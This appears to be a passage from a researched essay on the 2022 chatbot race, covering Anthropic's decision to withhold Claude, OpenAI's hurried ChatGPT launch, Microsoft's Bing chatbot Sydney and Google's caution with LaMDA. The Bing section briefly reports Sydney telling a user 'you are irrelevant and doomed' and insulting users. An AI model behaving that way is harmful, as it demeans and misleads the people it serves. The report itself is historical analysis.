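Publishing the paper while withholding Claude was less inconsistent than it sounds. Amodei worried mainly about how other companies would react to seeing a chatbot succeed with the public, and a technical paper does not provoke that reaction. OpenAI had also published its InstructGPT procedure a month earlier, so Anthropic's paper revealed less than it would have otherwise. There is also a safety argument for publishing, because a method for making assistants harmless does the most good if other laboratories use it.

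But the paper does limit what Anthropic could have delayed. Two laboratories had by then explained how to build a system like Claude, so Anthropic's silence did little to stop a competitor from building one. It could only affect how soon the public, investors and executives noticed what such systems could do. The overhang grew every month that the laboratories improved their chatbots without showing them to the public.

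### Whether a Claude launch would have caused a breakthrough

Amodei's restraint in not releasing Claude delayed the public breakthrough only if a release would have caused one before 30 November, or pushed someone else into causing one by then.

Claude might have succeeded if Anthropic had released it. Amodei considered it far more powerful than any chatbot he had seen, and Perrigo describes the team as in awe of it. Vox calls Claude very similar to OpenAI's GPT models, which is unsurprising because Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. If Christiano is right that ChatGPT only exposed an existing overhang, a good enough Claude on a free website would have exposed it too. Anthropic did not have a mass audience in mind, but OpenAI had not expected one for ChatGPT either.

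It is less clear that a company of 50 people could have served the users. The New York Times put ChatGPT's traffic at five million visits a day. Claude's size is undisclosed, so this estimate assumes that it had the same traffic, was as large as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and wrote about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per visit. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 350 billion operations at this size. Five million visits would then require about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a day, or 30 petaflop/s-days. Two months of this comes to 1,800 petaflop/s-days, about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

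The real requirement would have been larger, because a chip generating text piece by piece spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so it is much less efficient than during training. If it is a tenth as efficient, two months of service would take as much chip time as training GPT-3 five times. Peaks in traffic and processing what users type would add to this. Anthropic could hardly have spared that much computing from its research, so it would have had to rent more at short notice.

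Anthropic could have paid for this, at least for a while. At an assumed five cents a visit, five million visits a day would have cost $7.5 million a month. Similarweb's much higher estimate of 20 million visits a day would raise that to $30 million, and the $580 million that Anthropic had raised in April would have covered that for about 19 months if the company had spent the money on nothing else. But Anthropic had raised the money to study increasingly powerful models, and the investor who had provided most of it went bankrupt that November, 19 days before ChatGPT's launch. A chatbot with millions of users would probably have attracted new investors quickly, as ChatGPT did.

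OpenAI had other advantages that Anthropic could not have bought quickly. Microsoft was an investor. OpenAI had also run a service for software developers since 2020, so its engineers had practice keeping large models available to many customers at once. Its website already drew millions of visits a month, while hardly anyone outside the AI industry had heard of Anthropic. Amazon, which later supplied Anthropic with infrastructure and distribution as well as money, did not invest until September 2023.

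The strongest evidence that an earlier launch would have been small is Anthropic's caution in March 2023. ChatGPT had by then proved that tens of millions of people wanted a chatbot, and Anthropic still admitted only approved users. A company that was so careful when demand was certain would probably have been at least as careful in August 2022. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because one can object that OpenAI already had the mass market by March and that selling to businesses was the sensible choice for a latecomer. In Singh's description of this approach, a user of the workspace company Notion could come across Claude at work without having to choose a chatbot.

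A small launch could still have mattered, because Amodei was worried about a race between companies as well as the public's reaction. OpenAI's managers could have felt threatened by Claude even if far fewer than 30 million people were using it. If a limited release had persuaded them to launch their own chatbot in October, OpenAI would still have made the public breakthrough, but a month earlier.

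A rough estimate can include both possibilities. Suppose Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August, with a 30 per cent chance of causing a breakthrough straight away. If it failed to, suppose there was an even chance that OpenAI would have responded by launching ChatGPT one month earlier than it did. The expected time gained by holding Claude back is then 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 months. Raising the chance of an immediate breakthrough to 70 per cent gives 2.25 months. These probabilities are guesses, but the gain cannot exceed three months under any of them unless Claude was ready for release before the end of August. "A few months" is therefore close to the most that Anthropic can have gained, and one or two months seems more likely.

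Anthropic also can't take full credit for the delay. Amodei said on the podcast that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. In the autumn of 2022, Google and DeepMind were also keeping LaMDA and Sparrow from the general public. If either had released a breakthrough chatbot in September, Anthropic's restraint would have gained no time. The delay depended on all of these companies, so each could describe the same months as its own contribution. For a while, the industry was close to the case in which every company holds back, though no agreement kept it there.

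### Holding back as a signal

The decision may also have been valuable as evidence about Anthropic. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner interpreted it as a costly signal in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

Every AI company says it cares about safety, whether or not it does, so outsiders learn very little from the claim. They learn more from a costly signal, which is an action that requires so much sacrifice that a company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to take it. Giving up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot looks like such a signal. Perrigo reports that many people in the AI safety community saw it this way, and trusted Amodei's warnings about AI more than similar warnings from Altman.

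How much observers should have learned from Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back depends on how likely an ordinary company would have been to do the same. Suppose an observer starts out 50 per cent confident that a company puts safety first. If a company that puts safety first would hold back a model like Claude 80 per cent of the time, and an ordinary company 20 per cent of the time, seeing the company hold back should raise that confidence to 80 per cent. But an ordinary start-up with few servers, no audience and no consumer product might well have held back half the time for practical reasons, in which case the observer's confidence should rise only to about 62 per cent.

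So the strength of the signal and the length of the delay both depend on how widely Claude would have been used. If it was likely to become a sensation, Anthropic made a large sacrifice and gained the world a couple of months, but both the sacrifice and the delay were small if a launch would have reached a few thousand approved users. Anthropic's admirers can't consistently argue that the sacrifice was enormous and also that a 50-person company had no hope of serving the public.

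Perrigo writes that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but nobody knew in August 2022 that a free chatbot would be worth that much. The strength of the signal depends on the cost Amodei expected at the time, which was presumably much smaller, though Perrigo says Amodei knew that a release could bring the company fame and fortune. Losing the consumer market also did no lasting damage. According to Financial Express, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The company may even have recovered some of the original cost through its reputation for caution. Jack Clark, one of the founders, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show that safer technology makes more money.

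Withholding Claude in 2022 could signal Anthropic's concern for safety only to people who knew the chatbot existed, and almost nobody did. The public could not admire the company's restraint, and competitors could not follow its example. If Anthropic had announced that it was keeping a remarkable chatbot private for safety's sake, every competitor would have learned that such a chatbot was possible and that a rival had one, which is much of what Amodei wanted to avoid. Secrecy protected the delay, but it meant that the story of Claude improved Anthropic's reputation only after the race had begun. By contrast, in April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview while restricting it to selected organisations.

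It is also unclear how much a decision from 2022 reveals about the company today. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This gives its directors more legal room to forgo a profitable launch than directors of most companies have. The blog thezvi, after a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would slow the development of the most advanced systems only together with the rest of the industry. That position is a reasonable lesson to draw from the prisoner's dilemma, but it differs from Anthropic's policy in August 2022.

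### The objection that OpenAI knew

Critics of Anthropic object that OpenAI learned about Claude even though it had not been released to the public. The two companies were in the same city, and many of their employees were former colleagues. When Anthropic explained its decision in March 2023, one critic said that news of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's staff, and guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. The critic gave this guess only about a 30 per cent chance of being true, but thought it likelier than any other explanation.

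OpenAI could learn little from such a rumour about how to build a chatbot, since it had invented much of the method and Anthropic had published its own version. OpenAI's researchers also knew from InstructGPT that the method worked, which is often the most useful thing a competitor can learn. But they could learn that a rival had a chatbot good enough to release and might release it at any time. A rumour may even be more alarming than a launch, because competitors don't learn from it that the rival has decided to wait.

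Anthropic's defenders replied that the company still deserved credit for going against its own interests. They said it could have had the investment and excitement that OpenAI got, and that OpenAI, not Anthropic, chose to release ChatGPT. One of them ranked a laboratory's options by how much each speeds up the race. From least to most, they were building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it in public, and releasing it. This put Anthropic in the middle. The critics agreed that the distinctions were useful but did not think that avoiding the worst options made a decision good.

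Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides make different comparisons. Amodei compares keeping Claude private with releasing it. ChatGPT's launch date already includes any effect of the rumour, so the rumour does not reduce the one or two months that Anthropic may have gained over an August release. The critics compare keeping Claude private with never having built it. Suppose that without Claude, OpenAI would have launched its chatbot at the end of February 2023, and that the rumour brought this forward to November 2022. Anthropic would then have delayed the breakthrough by up to three months by not releasing Claude, but hastened it by three months by building Claude. Both sides would be right, and Anthropic would still have brought the breakthrough forward overall.

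Perrigo mentions a broader form of this criticism, that Anthropic adds to competitive pressure by building some of the most advanced models, whatever it does with them afterwards. Amodei answers that nobody can find out how dangerous such systems are without building and studying them. That is a reason to build Claude even if doing so speeds up competitors, but it doesn't show that the speedup was small. For the breakthrough of 2022, its size depends on when OpenAI would have released a chatbot if it had never heard of Claude.

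## What OpenAI and Microsoft had planned for early 2023

The most specific account of OpenAI's earlier plans comes from a June 2026 Reuters article, which The Indian Express also ran. According to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat-based assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later.

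OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. A launch on the reported plan would therefore have come 17 days before the cut-off. But the four people are unnamed, they spoke more than three years after the events, and "considered" is a weak word. Several OpenAI staff have described the same months under their own names.

### OpenAI's autumn of 2022

OpenAI had been working towards a chatbot for about a year. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers in a conversational interface. The team then put a similar interface on GPT-3.5. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) explains that the researchers originally wanted a chatbot to improve their models, because what people say in a conversation provides constant feedback for reinforcement learning.

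The company gave this chatbot to between 30 and 50 friends and relatives of its staff. John Schulman, whose team had built it, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that the testers basically liked it but that nobody raved about it. Liam Fedus, another researcher, recalled that about 10 per cent of the testers used it every day. Two start-up founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that many testers did not know what to talk to it about.

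GPT-4 then drew attention away from the chatbot for a while, Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024, though his team had already been thinking about a public release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and he said the first versions that followed instructions excited everyone at the company. They also made things up and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" answers, so OpenAI could not release them yet. The researchers later combined the training data from the two projects because the chat models were easier to use and better at identifying gaps in their knowledge.

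Around the time GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also decided to make a product for consumers. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, gave the reasons in a 2025 podcast interview, Rachitsky's *Nick Turley*. OpenAI's existing product was for software developers, whose apps broke every time a model changed, and the company heard from the apps' users only through the developers. Volunteers therefore held a hackathon to build things with GPT-4, and everyone's idea was some version of a "super assistant". They made a bot that joined meetings and a tool for writing code, but testers kept trying to use these for other purposes.

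Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on specialised tools, then brought it back in November after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company. Kahn adds that OpenAI lacked the right data to train expert chatbots for particular professions.

When the order to launch came, OpenAI had an unreleased chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and a separate group trying to turn GPT-4 into an assistant. Christina Kim, one of the researchers, told The Verge that much of the system already existed. The staff cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and spent most of the two weeks before launch on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, told Andrew Mayne on the company's podcast that OpenAI was still deciding the night before whether to go ahead.

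### Why the company hurried

The best early report appeared two months after the launch. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, who had spoken to three people with knowledge of OpenAI's inner workings. They said OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 "along with a few chatbots" that would let people try it. But some executives worried that rivals might upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4, and thought that releasing an older model would bring in feedback to improve the new one. ChatGPT launched 13 days after the order to release the older model.

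This agrees with the Reuters account on nearly everything, but it does not name Anthropic. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, that executives had heard Anthropic was testing a chatbot and would soon release it, but that Anthropic had no such plan. That fits Amodei's decision in the summer to keep Claude private.

Staff who have spoken publicly give other reasons. Fedus and Kim remember that Schulman settled an argument over whether to wait for GPT-4. He and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Turley says that after months of prototypes he wanted to see how people would use the technology, and announced that the team would ship in ten days. Forbes mentions the sudden growth in activity around AI tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. Altman had worried about its maker, Stability, in his October email to the board.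 Kahn suggests that OpenAI may have wanted publicity because it was raising money, though the company called the timing a coincidence.

The accounts also disagree about who made the decision. Reuters credits Altman, The Verge says Schulman made the final call, Turley describes setting the deadline himself, and Roose refers to executives. All of them may be partly right, since a chief executive could have ordered a launch that a researcher had been requesting, and a product manager could then have scheduled it.

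The reasons are mostly compatible too. A wish for feedback explains why OpenAI would release a chatbot, but fear of a rival better explains why staff had to do it over a holiday when a much better model was nearly ready. Employees speaking on the record have an obvious reason to talk about learning from users instead of beating a competitor, so their silence about Anthropic is weak evidence against the rumour.

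The unnamed sources also call for caution. Roose, Hao and Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not independently confirm one another. By June 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and many readers were interested in their rivalry. The rumour was probably a cause of the hurry, but nobody has shown that OpenAI would have waited until March without it.

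If the rumour alone moved the launch from 14 March to 30 November, building Claude hastened the breakthrough by almost three and a half months, which is longer than the delay from keeping it private. But the specialised tools had failed, and Schulman and Altman both favoured an early release, so OpenAI might well have launched its chatbot in January anyway. If a launch in mid-January was as likely as one in mid-March, the rumour brought the launch forward by an average of 75 days.

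If these accounts are accurate, the critic who guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT because of Claude was right that OpenAI hurried. But Claude wasn't the reason OpenAI began the project, which started in early 2022, before OpenAI could have learned much about Anthropic's chatbot.

### What the staff expected

OpenAI clearly intended to release a chatbot, but hardly anyone there foresaw a public breakthrough. The highest guess in the betting pool was 100,000 users. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. These may be two versions of the same event. According to the article that Willison (2023) quotes on the betting pool, many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened.

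Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" the chatbot, and that none of them had thought it was really useful. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement. A tenth of 30 million users is three million, which would have made ChatGPT a respectable product but not a public breakthrough.

OpenAI's behaviour before the launch supports its staff's claim that ChatGPT's success surprised them, though people often exaggerate their surprise after a success because it makes a better story. They launched just before the holidays, planning to come back afterwards, collect the data and, according to Turley, wind the service down. They had so little spare capacity that users in Japan crashed the site within hours.

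The staff had low expectations largely because they had already used GPT-4. Schulman told Manke that nobody was very excited about ChatGPT when a much smarter model was waiting. In November 2023, Brockman wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider. They were comparing ChatGPT with a model the public had never seen, so they underestimated how much it would impress people who had last used a chatbot for customer service. Recent failures also discouraged them. In November 2022, Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days.

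OpenAI could have caused a breakthrough in March without expecting one, as it did with ChatGPT. It released ChatGPT for modest reasons and could have released a GPT-4 assistant for the same reasons. However, a company can easily postpone a product that nobody values highly, and OpenAI had already shelved its chatbot once. The GPT-4 assistant was less likely to be postponed, because the staff did expect GPT-4 to be exciting.

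### Bing's chatbot before ChatGPT

OpenAI's technology could also reach the public through Microsoft. Microsoft had been putting simple chatbots into its search engine since 2017, according to Warren in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*. In late 2020 it began testing a single chatbot for general questions in India, under the code name Sydney. A few users in India and China noticed it the following year. Sydney relied on older methods far less powerful than OpenAI's models, and it made no impression on the wider public.

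That changed in the summer of 2022, when OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft. In *Building the New Bing*, published in February 2023, Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, called the model "game-changing" and much more powerful than GPT-3.5. Microsoft did not name the model at first, but confirmed on 14 March that it was GPT-4. GPT-4 finished training in August, so the Bing team must have seen it either before training ended or just after.

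A model like GPT-4 has no information about events after its training data ends, which is a serious handicap for a search engine. Microsoft addressed this with a system it named Prometheus. One component turns the user's question into a series of search queries, and Bing runs them. The model then writes an answer based on the results, with links to the pages. The Bing team disagreed about whether to add these answers to the ordinary results page or build a separate chat mode, and eventually did both.

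Ribas says the system spent several months in the lab before its release. Some ordinary users may also have used a version of it. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to those that made Sydney notorious in February. Warren's sources say Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, which suggests that Microsoft had changed the underlying model by then. Microsoft seems to have taken little notice of the complaint. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* quotes a tweet, apparently by someone working on Bing, which claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any such complaints. He later admitted that his team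 had missed some.

The Bing team was working with GPT-4 months before the public had heard of ChatGPT, so Bing Chat did not begin as a response to it. But because Bing Chat depended entirely on OpenAI for its model, it isn't evidence that another company would have developed the technology. It is mainly useful for judging what would have happened if OpenAI had held back its own chatbot while continuing to supply Microsoft.

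The new Bing's release date depended more on ChatGPT than its origin did. Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February (Kniskern, *Microsoft opens up about Prometheus, the model powering Bing Chat*). Warren's sources say the company had planned an event for late February and moved it up to counter Google's Bard. Google was hurrying because of ChatGPT, so without ChatGPT Microsoft would have had no reason to bring the event forward. Warren does not say when Microsoft chose the late-February date, so that date may also have been a response to ChatGPT's success.

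A launch in late February would also have had little time to reach tens of millions of people. Microsoft opened the chat feature to testers first, and Kahn puts Bing's share of the search market at about 3 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for Google. Bing Chat's early users had mostly heard of ChatGPT and wanted to compare the two. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft would have had to explain why people should talk to a search engine. Microsoft kept Sydney running after it insulted users partly because ChatGPT had shown how much the public wanted such a product. Without that evidence, the company might have withdrawn the chatbot, as Meta withdrew Galactica.

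On the other hand, Microsoft had much less to lose than Google. Google made $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022, and winning even a small part of that would have justified some embarrassment for Microsoft. GPT-4 was also the best language model anyone had, and Sydney's strange behaviour caused a sensation. A reasonable guess is that if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, Bing Chat would have had a one in ten chance of causing a public breakthrough by 31 March 2023, and a much better chance by the end of the summer.

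### How likely a launch in March was

OpenAI's own plan is the more important route, and Roose's earlier report describes it more firmly than Reuters does. Roose's sources described a plan to release chatbots with GPT-4, while Reuters' sources described something officials had once considered. Roose's sources also spoke before anyone outside OpenAI knew when GPT-4 would come out. Reuters' sources knew that it had appeared in March 2023, which may have influenced their memory of the assistant's intended date. The evidence for "early 2023" is therefore stronger than the evidence for March, but March remains the best estimate because GPT-4 was actually ready for release then.

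Even that date might have been different without ChatGPT. The chatbot's unexpected success took up staff and computing power that OpenAI could have used for GPT-4, but it also gave the company feedback and a reason to hurry, so the effects could easily have cancelled out. Kahn reported in January that GPT-4 was in beta testing and might appear imminently, so a delay of many months seems unlikely.

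OpenAI was more likely to restrict access than to miss the date. It had announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted people from a waiting list until late September. It restricted GPT-4 in a similar way at first. Cost was another reason to limit access. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. ChatGPT cost a few cents a conversation even with the older GPT-3.5, and a free GPT-4 assistant would have cost more. OpenAI could have avoided that extra cost by offering GPT-3.5 for free and charging for GPT-4, as it did in reality, but only if someone at the company had thought the free version worth releasing.

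OpenAI still had strong reasons to go ahead. It had wanted a direct relationship with consumers since August. Its researchers had already added the chat data to GPT-4's training, so the model was going to be good at conversation whatever the company did with it. Altman and Schulman both favoured releasing things early, and news of Anthropic's chatbot would presumably have kept reaching them through the winter.

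Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI would have kept a public chatbot in its plans, a 75 per cent chance that it would have made the chatbot free and open to everyone from the start, and a 75 per cent chance that it would have launched by 31 March. Multiplying these gives a 51 per cent chance of a free, open launch by that date. The figures are guesses, but only quite extreme ones would make such a launch nearly certain or very unlikely.

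Such a launch would still have needed time to gain users. ChatGPT took about 65 days to pass 30 million users, according to New York Times figures. At that rate, a chatbot launched on 14 March would have passed 30 million around 18 May. If its growth had been even, it would have had about eight million users by 31 March, 17 days after launch. The higher estimate from UBS, 57 million visitors in December, implies about 31 million after 17 days, just enough to pass the 30 million mark. People whose first chatbot was GPT-4 might have spread the news faster, but OpenAI would also have had more trouble serving them.

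If OpenAI had kept to its earlier plans, the headlines might well have started before the end of March, but the audience of tens of millions would probably have arrived in April or May. The chance of a full breakthrough by the cut-off was perhaps one in five, including the possibility that OpenAI released its GPT-3.5 chatbot in January or that Bing succeeded first. The chance of a breakthrough by the end of the summer was probably above four in five. On these estimates, the order to ship in two weeks most likely brought the breakthrough forward by three to six months.

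## Why Google did not release LaMDA and what might have changed its mind

If OpenAI had not released a chatbot before April 2023, Google would have been the company best equipped to do so. Its researchers had invented the transformer, it designed its own AI chips, and billions of people used its search engine. It had also been working on chatbots for open-ended conversation since before GPT-3.

### Meena and LaMDA

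In January 2020, Google researchers presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*). To measure how well it talked, they asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question lowers the scores of bots that give evasive replies. A trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time but was never specific, so the average of its two scores was 35 per cent.

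In free conversations, Meena averaged 79 per cent. People talking to each other scored 86 per cent, and Cleverbot and Mitsuku, the best older chatbots in the comparison, scored 56 per cent. Adiwardana and colleagues found that the better a version of Meena predicted text, the higher it scored, which suggested that larger models would talk better. They thank Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for comments on a draft, so OpenAI knew of this result early. But the fixed test conversations were mostly small talk and included no basic arithmetic.

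Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021. The following January, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. They were trained on 1.56 trillion words, and half of the training data came from conversations on public forums. Training the largest version took about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's chips, or roughly 4,100 petaflop/s-days. That is 13 per cent more computing than GPT-3 required, so Google had a model on GPT-3's scale.

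Thoppilan and colleagues measured quality, safety and groundedness. For quality, they kept Meena's two questions and added a third, whether a reply was interesting. For safety, they wrote a list of objectives based on Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its AI work. A reply passed if, for each objective, at least two of three crowd workers saw no violation. The test conversations came from a set that included deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Groundedness was the share of replies with claims about the world that an authoritative source supported.

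Google then trained the model to predict the crowd workers' ratings of its own replies. LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded those it rated unsafe and chose the best of the rest. In that choice, how sensible a reply was counted three times as much as how specific or how interesting it was. LaMDA also learned to check its drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. This process used human judgements but was not RLHF, because Google did not use reinforcement learning to adjust the model to earn higher ratings.

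| Measure | 137-billion-parameter model before this training (%) | LaMDA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes sense | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Grounded | 57.9 | 73.2 |

For comparison, crowd workers wrote replies to the same conversations. LaMDA's replies scored close to theirs on several measures and higher on interestingness, though Thoppilan and colleagues point out that the workers had no financial incentive to be interesting. LaMDA scored far lower than the workers on safety, and on groundedness when the workers could look things up.

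A safety score of 95.2 per cent means that about one reply in 21 failed. Suppose a public LaMDA had matched ChatGPT's five million visits a day, and one visitor in a hundred had tried to provoke it and each got five replies. At that rate, it would have given about 12,000 unsafe replies a day, any one of which could have made the news. LaMDA was even less reliable on facts. In one conversation it correctly wrote that there was no evidence Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then wrote a few lines later that he had brought back moon rock.

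ChatGPT also made things up, and OpenAI released it anyway, so these scores do not prove that LaMDA was unfit for release. They do suggest that LaMDA was a different kind of product from ChatGPT. Thoppilan and colleagues show it telling jokes, writing short pieces of code and explaining how to make a key lime pie, but their main tests rewarded good conversation, not the ability to do long tasks such as drafting an essay. They called their work a recipe from which Google could eventually make versions for particular applications.

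### The Lemoine affair and the AI Test Kitchen

At its developer conference in May 2022, Google presented the AI Test Kitchen, an app in which outsiders could try LaMDA. A limited group got access in August. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, they could use LaMDA only in structured scenarios, not for open-ended conversation.

In June, between the announcement and the opening, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine claimed publicly that LaMDA was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. Google and most experts rejected the claim, and Google fired him in July. Robison (2022) reports in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I* that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, was still denying the claim on stage in September.

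The Lemoine affair gave Google one more reason to be careful. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned in January that people might ascribe a personality to such systems. If one of Google's own engineers could believe that LaMDA was conscious, some members of the public would too. But there is little sign that the affair changed the company's plans. Google had designed the Test Kitchen as a restricted trial before Lemoine spoke out, and opened it two months afterwards.

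In the summer of 2022, newspapers around the world described LaMDA as so fluent that it had convinced an engineer it was a person. Hardly anyone could try it, and the story did not change what investors or governments expected of AI. Reading about a capable chatbot evidently had much less effect than using one, which fits Christiano's view that easy access was essential to ChatGPT's success.

### Reputation, errors, advertising, cost and review

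At an all-hands meeting in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which cites a CNBC report. Gizmodo adds that they contrasted Google with start-ups that had little to lose. If LaMDA produced hateful misinformation, people might also stop trusting Google's search results.

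This is the best-documented of Google's reasons. The executives had a motive to present a decision that suddenly looked bad as prudent, but Google had acted the same way for almost three years, since Meena. There was also a well-known precedent in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users taught to make racist remarks within 24 hours. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reports that James Manyika, another senior Google executive, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" at a conference in December.

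Factual errors were a particular danger for Google because its main product is finding true information. 9to5Google (2022) reports that Dean told the meeting that conversational answers met a real need, but that chatbots may invent an answer when they are unsure. In February 2023, Google's promotional demo of Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. Investors may have been reacting partly to Microsoft's new Bing, but ChatGPT had made many similar mistakes without comparable harm to OpenAI. Google's leaders were therefore probably right that an error would harm Google more than OpenAI.

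The threat to search advertising is harder to assess. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022 that digital advertising had brought in more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue the year before. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing start-up, told them that nobody who gets a perfect answer will click on an advertisement. This was a strong incentive to hold LaMDA back, but the claim that it influenced Google comes from outsiders. Google's leaders did not give it as a reason, though they would have been unlikely to do so in a meeting that might leak.

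Worries about reputation and worries about advertising would both have led Google to use language models inside its search engine and keep the chatbot away from the public, which is what it did. The Independent mentions that technology from LaMDA already helped search recognise people who might need personal help, and Pichai has since credited earlier transformer models with some of the largest improvements in search quality. If the chatbot had become reliable, a Google worried about its reputation would have released it, while a Google protecting its advertising would still have hesitated. LaMDA never became reliable enough to test this before ChatGPT came out.

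Cost justified keeping LaMDA out of Google's search engine, but not withholding it as a separate chatbot. Search brought in about $440 million a day in the first nine months of 2022. If Google handled around eight billion searches a day, it earned five or six cents on each, not much more than a ChatGPT conversation cost, so answering every search with LaMDA would have consumed much of that revenue. A separate chatbot with ChatGPT's traffic would have cost about $7.5 million a month at five cents a visit, less than 0.1 per cent of search revenue. Even if LaMDA had cost 16 times as much because it wrote 16 candidates for every reply, as the version without the extra training did, the total would have been under 1 per cent.

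The evidence about internal review is mostly indirect. Google's AI Principles shaped LaMDA's safety tests from the beginning, so any launch would have had to satisfy the people who applied those rules. Grant and Metz report that after ChatGPT's release, Google reassigned staff from Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release new AI products. If Google could speed up launches this way, it had presumably been slowing them down before. Internal review was probably how worries about reputation and errors led to months of delay, rather than a separate reason for it.

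Pichai gave a more technical explanation in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said Google had constrained the Test Kitchen because it had no complete version of LaMDA trained with RLHF, and the version he had seen was too toxic to release. This supports the idea that RLHF mattered most to cautious companies.

The lack of an RLHF version of LaMDA in November is better evidence that Google was in no hurry than that it was unable to make one. OpenAI's procedure was public and cheap to run, and DeepMind had already used RLHF for Sparrow. A company in a hurry to launch a chatbot would have used OpenAI's procedure and DeepMind's experience.

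Pichai also suggested why OpenAI might have been more confident. OpenAI could see people using its models to program through GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. The improvement from one model to the next was more obvious in code than in conversation, and Google may have missed that signal.

Google's caution also drove away two of the people most likely to change its mind. Daniel De Freitas had led the work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer was one of the inventors of the transformer. Both worked on LaMDA, but a footnote in Thoppilan and colleagues' paper indicates that they had left Google by the time it appeared. They had wanted Google to release its chatbot, and they went on to found Character.AI, which released one. Their departure left Google with fewer senior people arguing for a launch, and Character.AI's chatbot did not worry Google enough to make it release its own. Google hired both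 men back in 2024.

### Whether Google would have launched without ChatGPT

The Test Kitchen is the only clear evidence from before 30 November 2022 that Google meant to give the public access to LaMDA, and it shows that Google planned to widen access in small steps. All the other evidence comes from statements made after ChatGPT had embarrassed the company.

At the December meeting, Dean said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai said it had a lot planned. But according to The Independent, the technology would stay mainly inside search until Google was more confident in its reliability. Neither is reported to have given a date for a public chatbot, although announcing an imminent launch would have been the easiest way to reassure worried employees.

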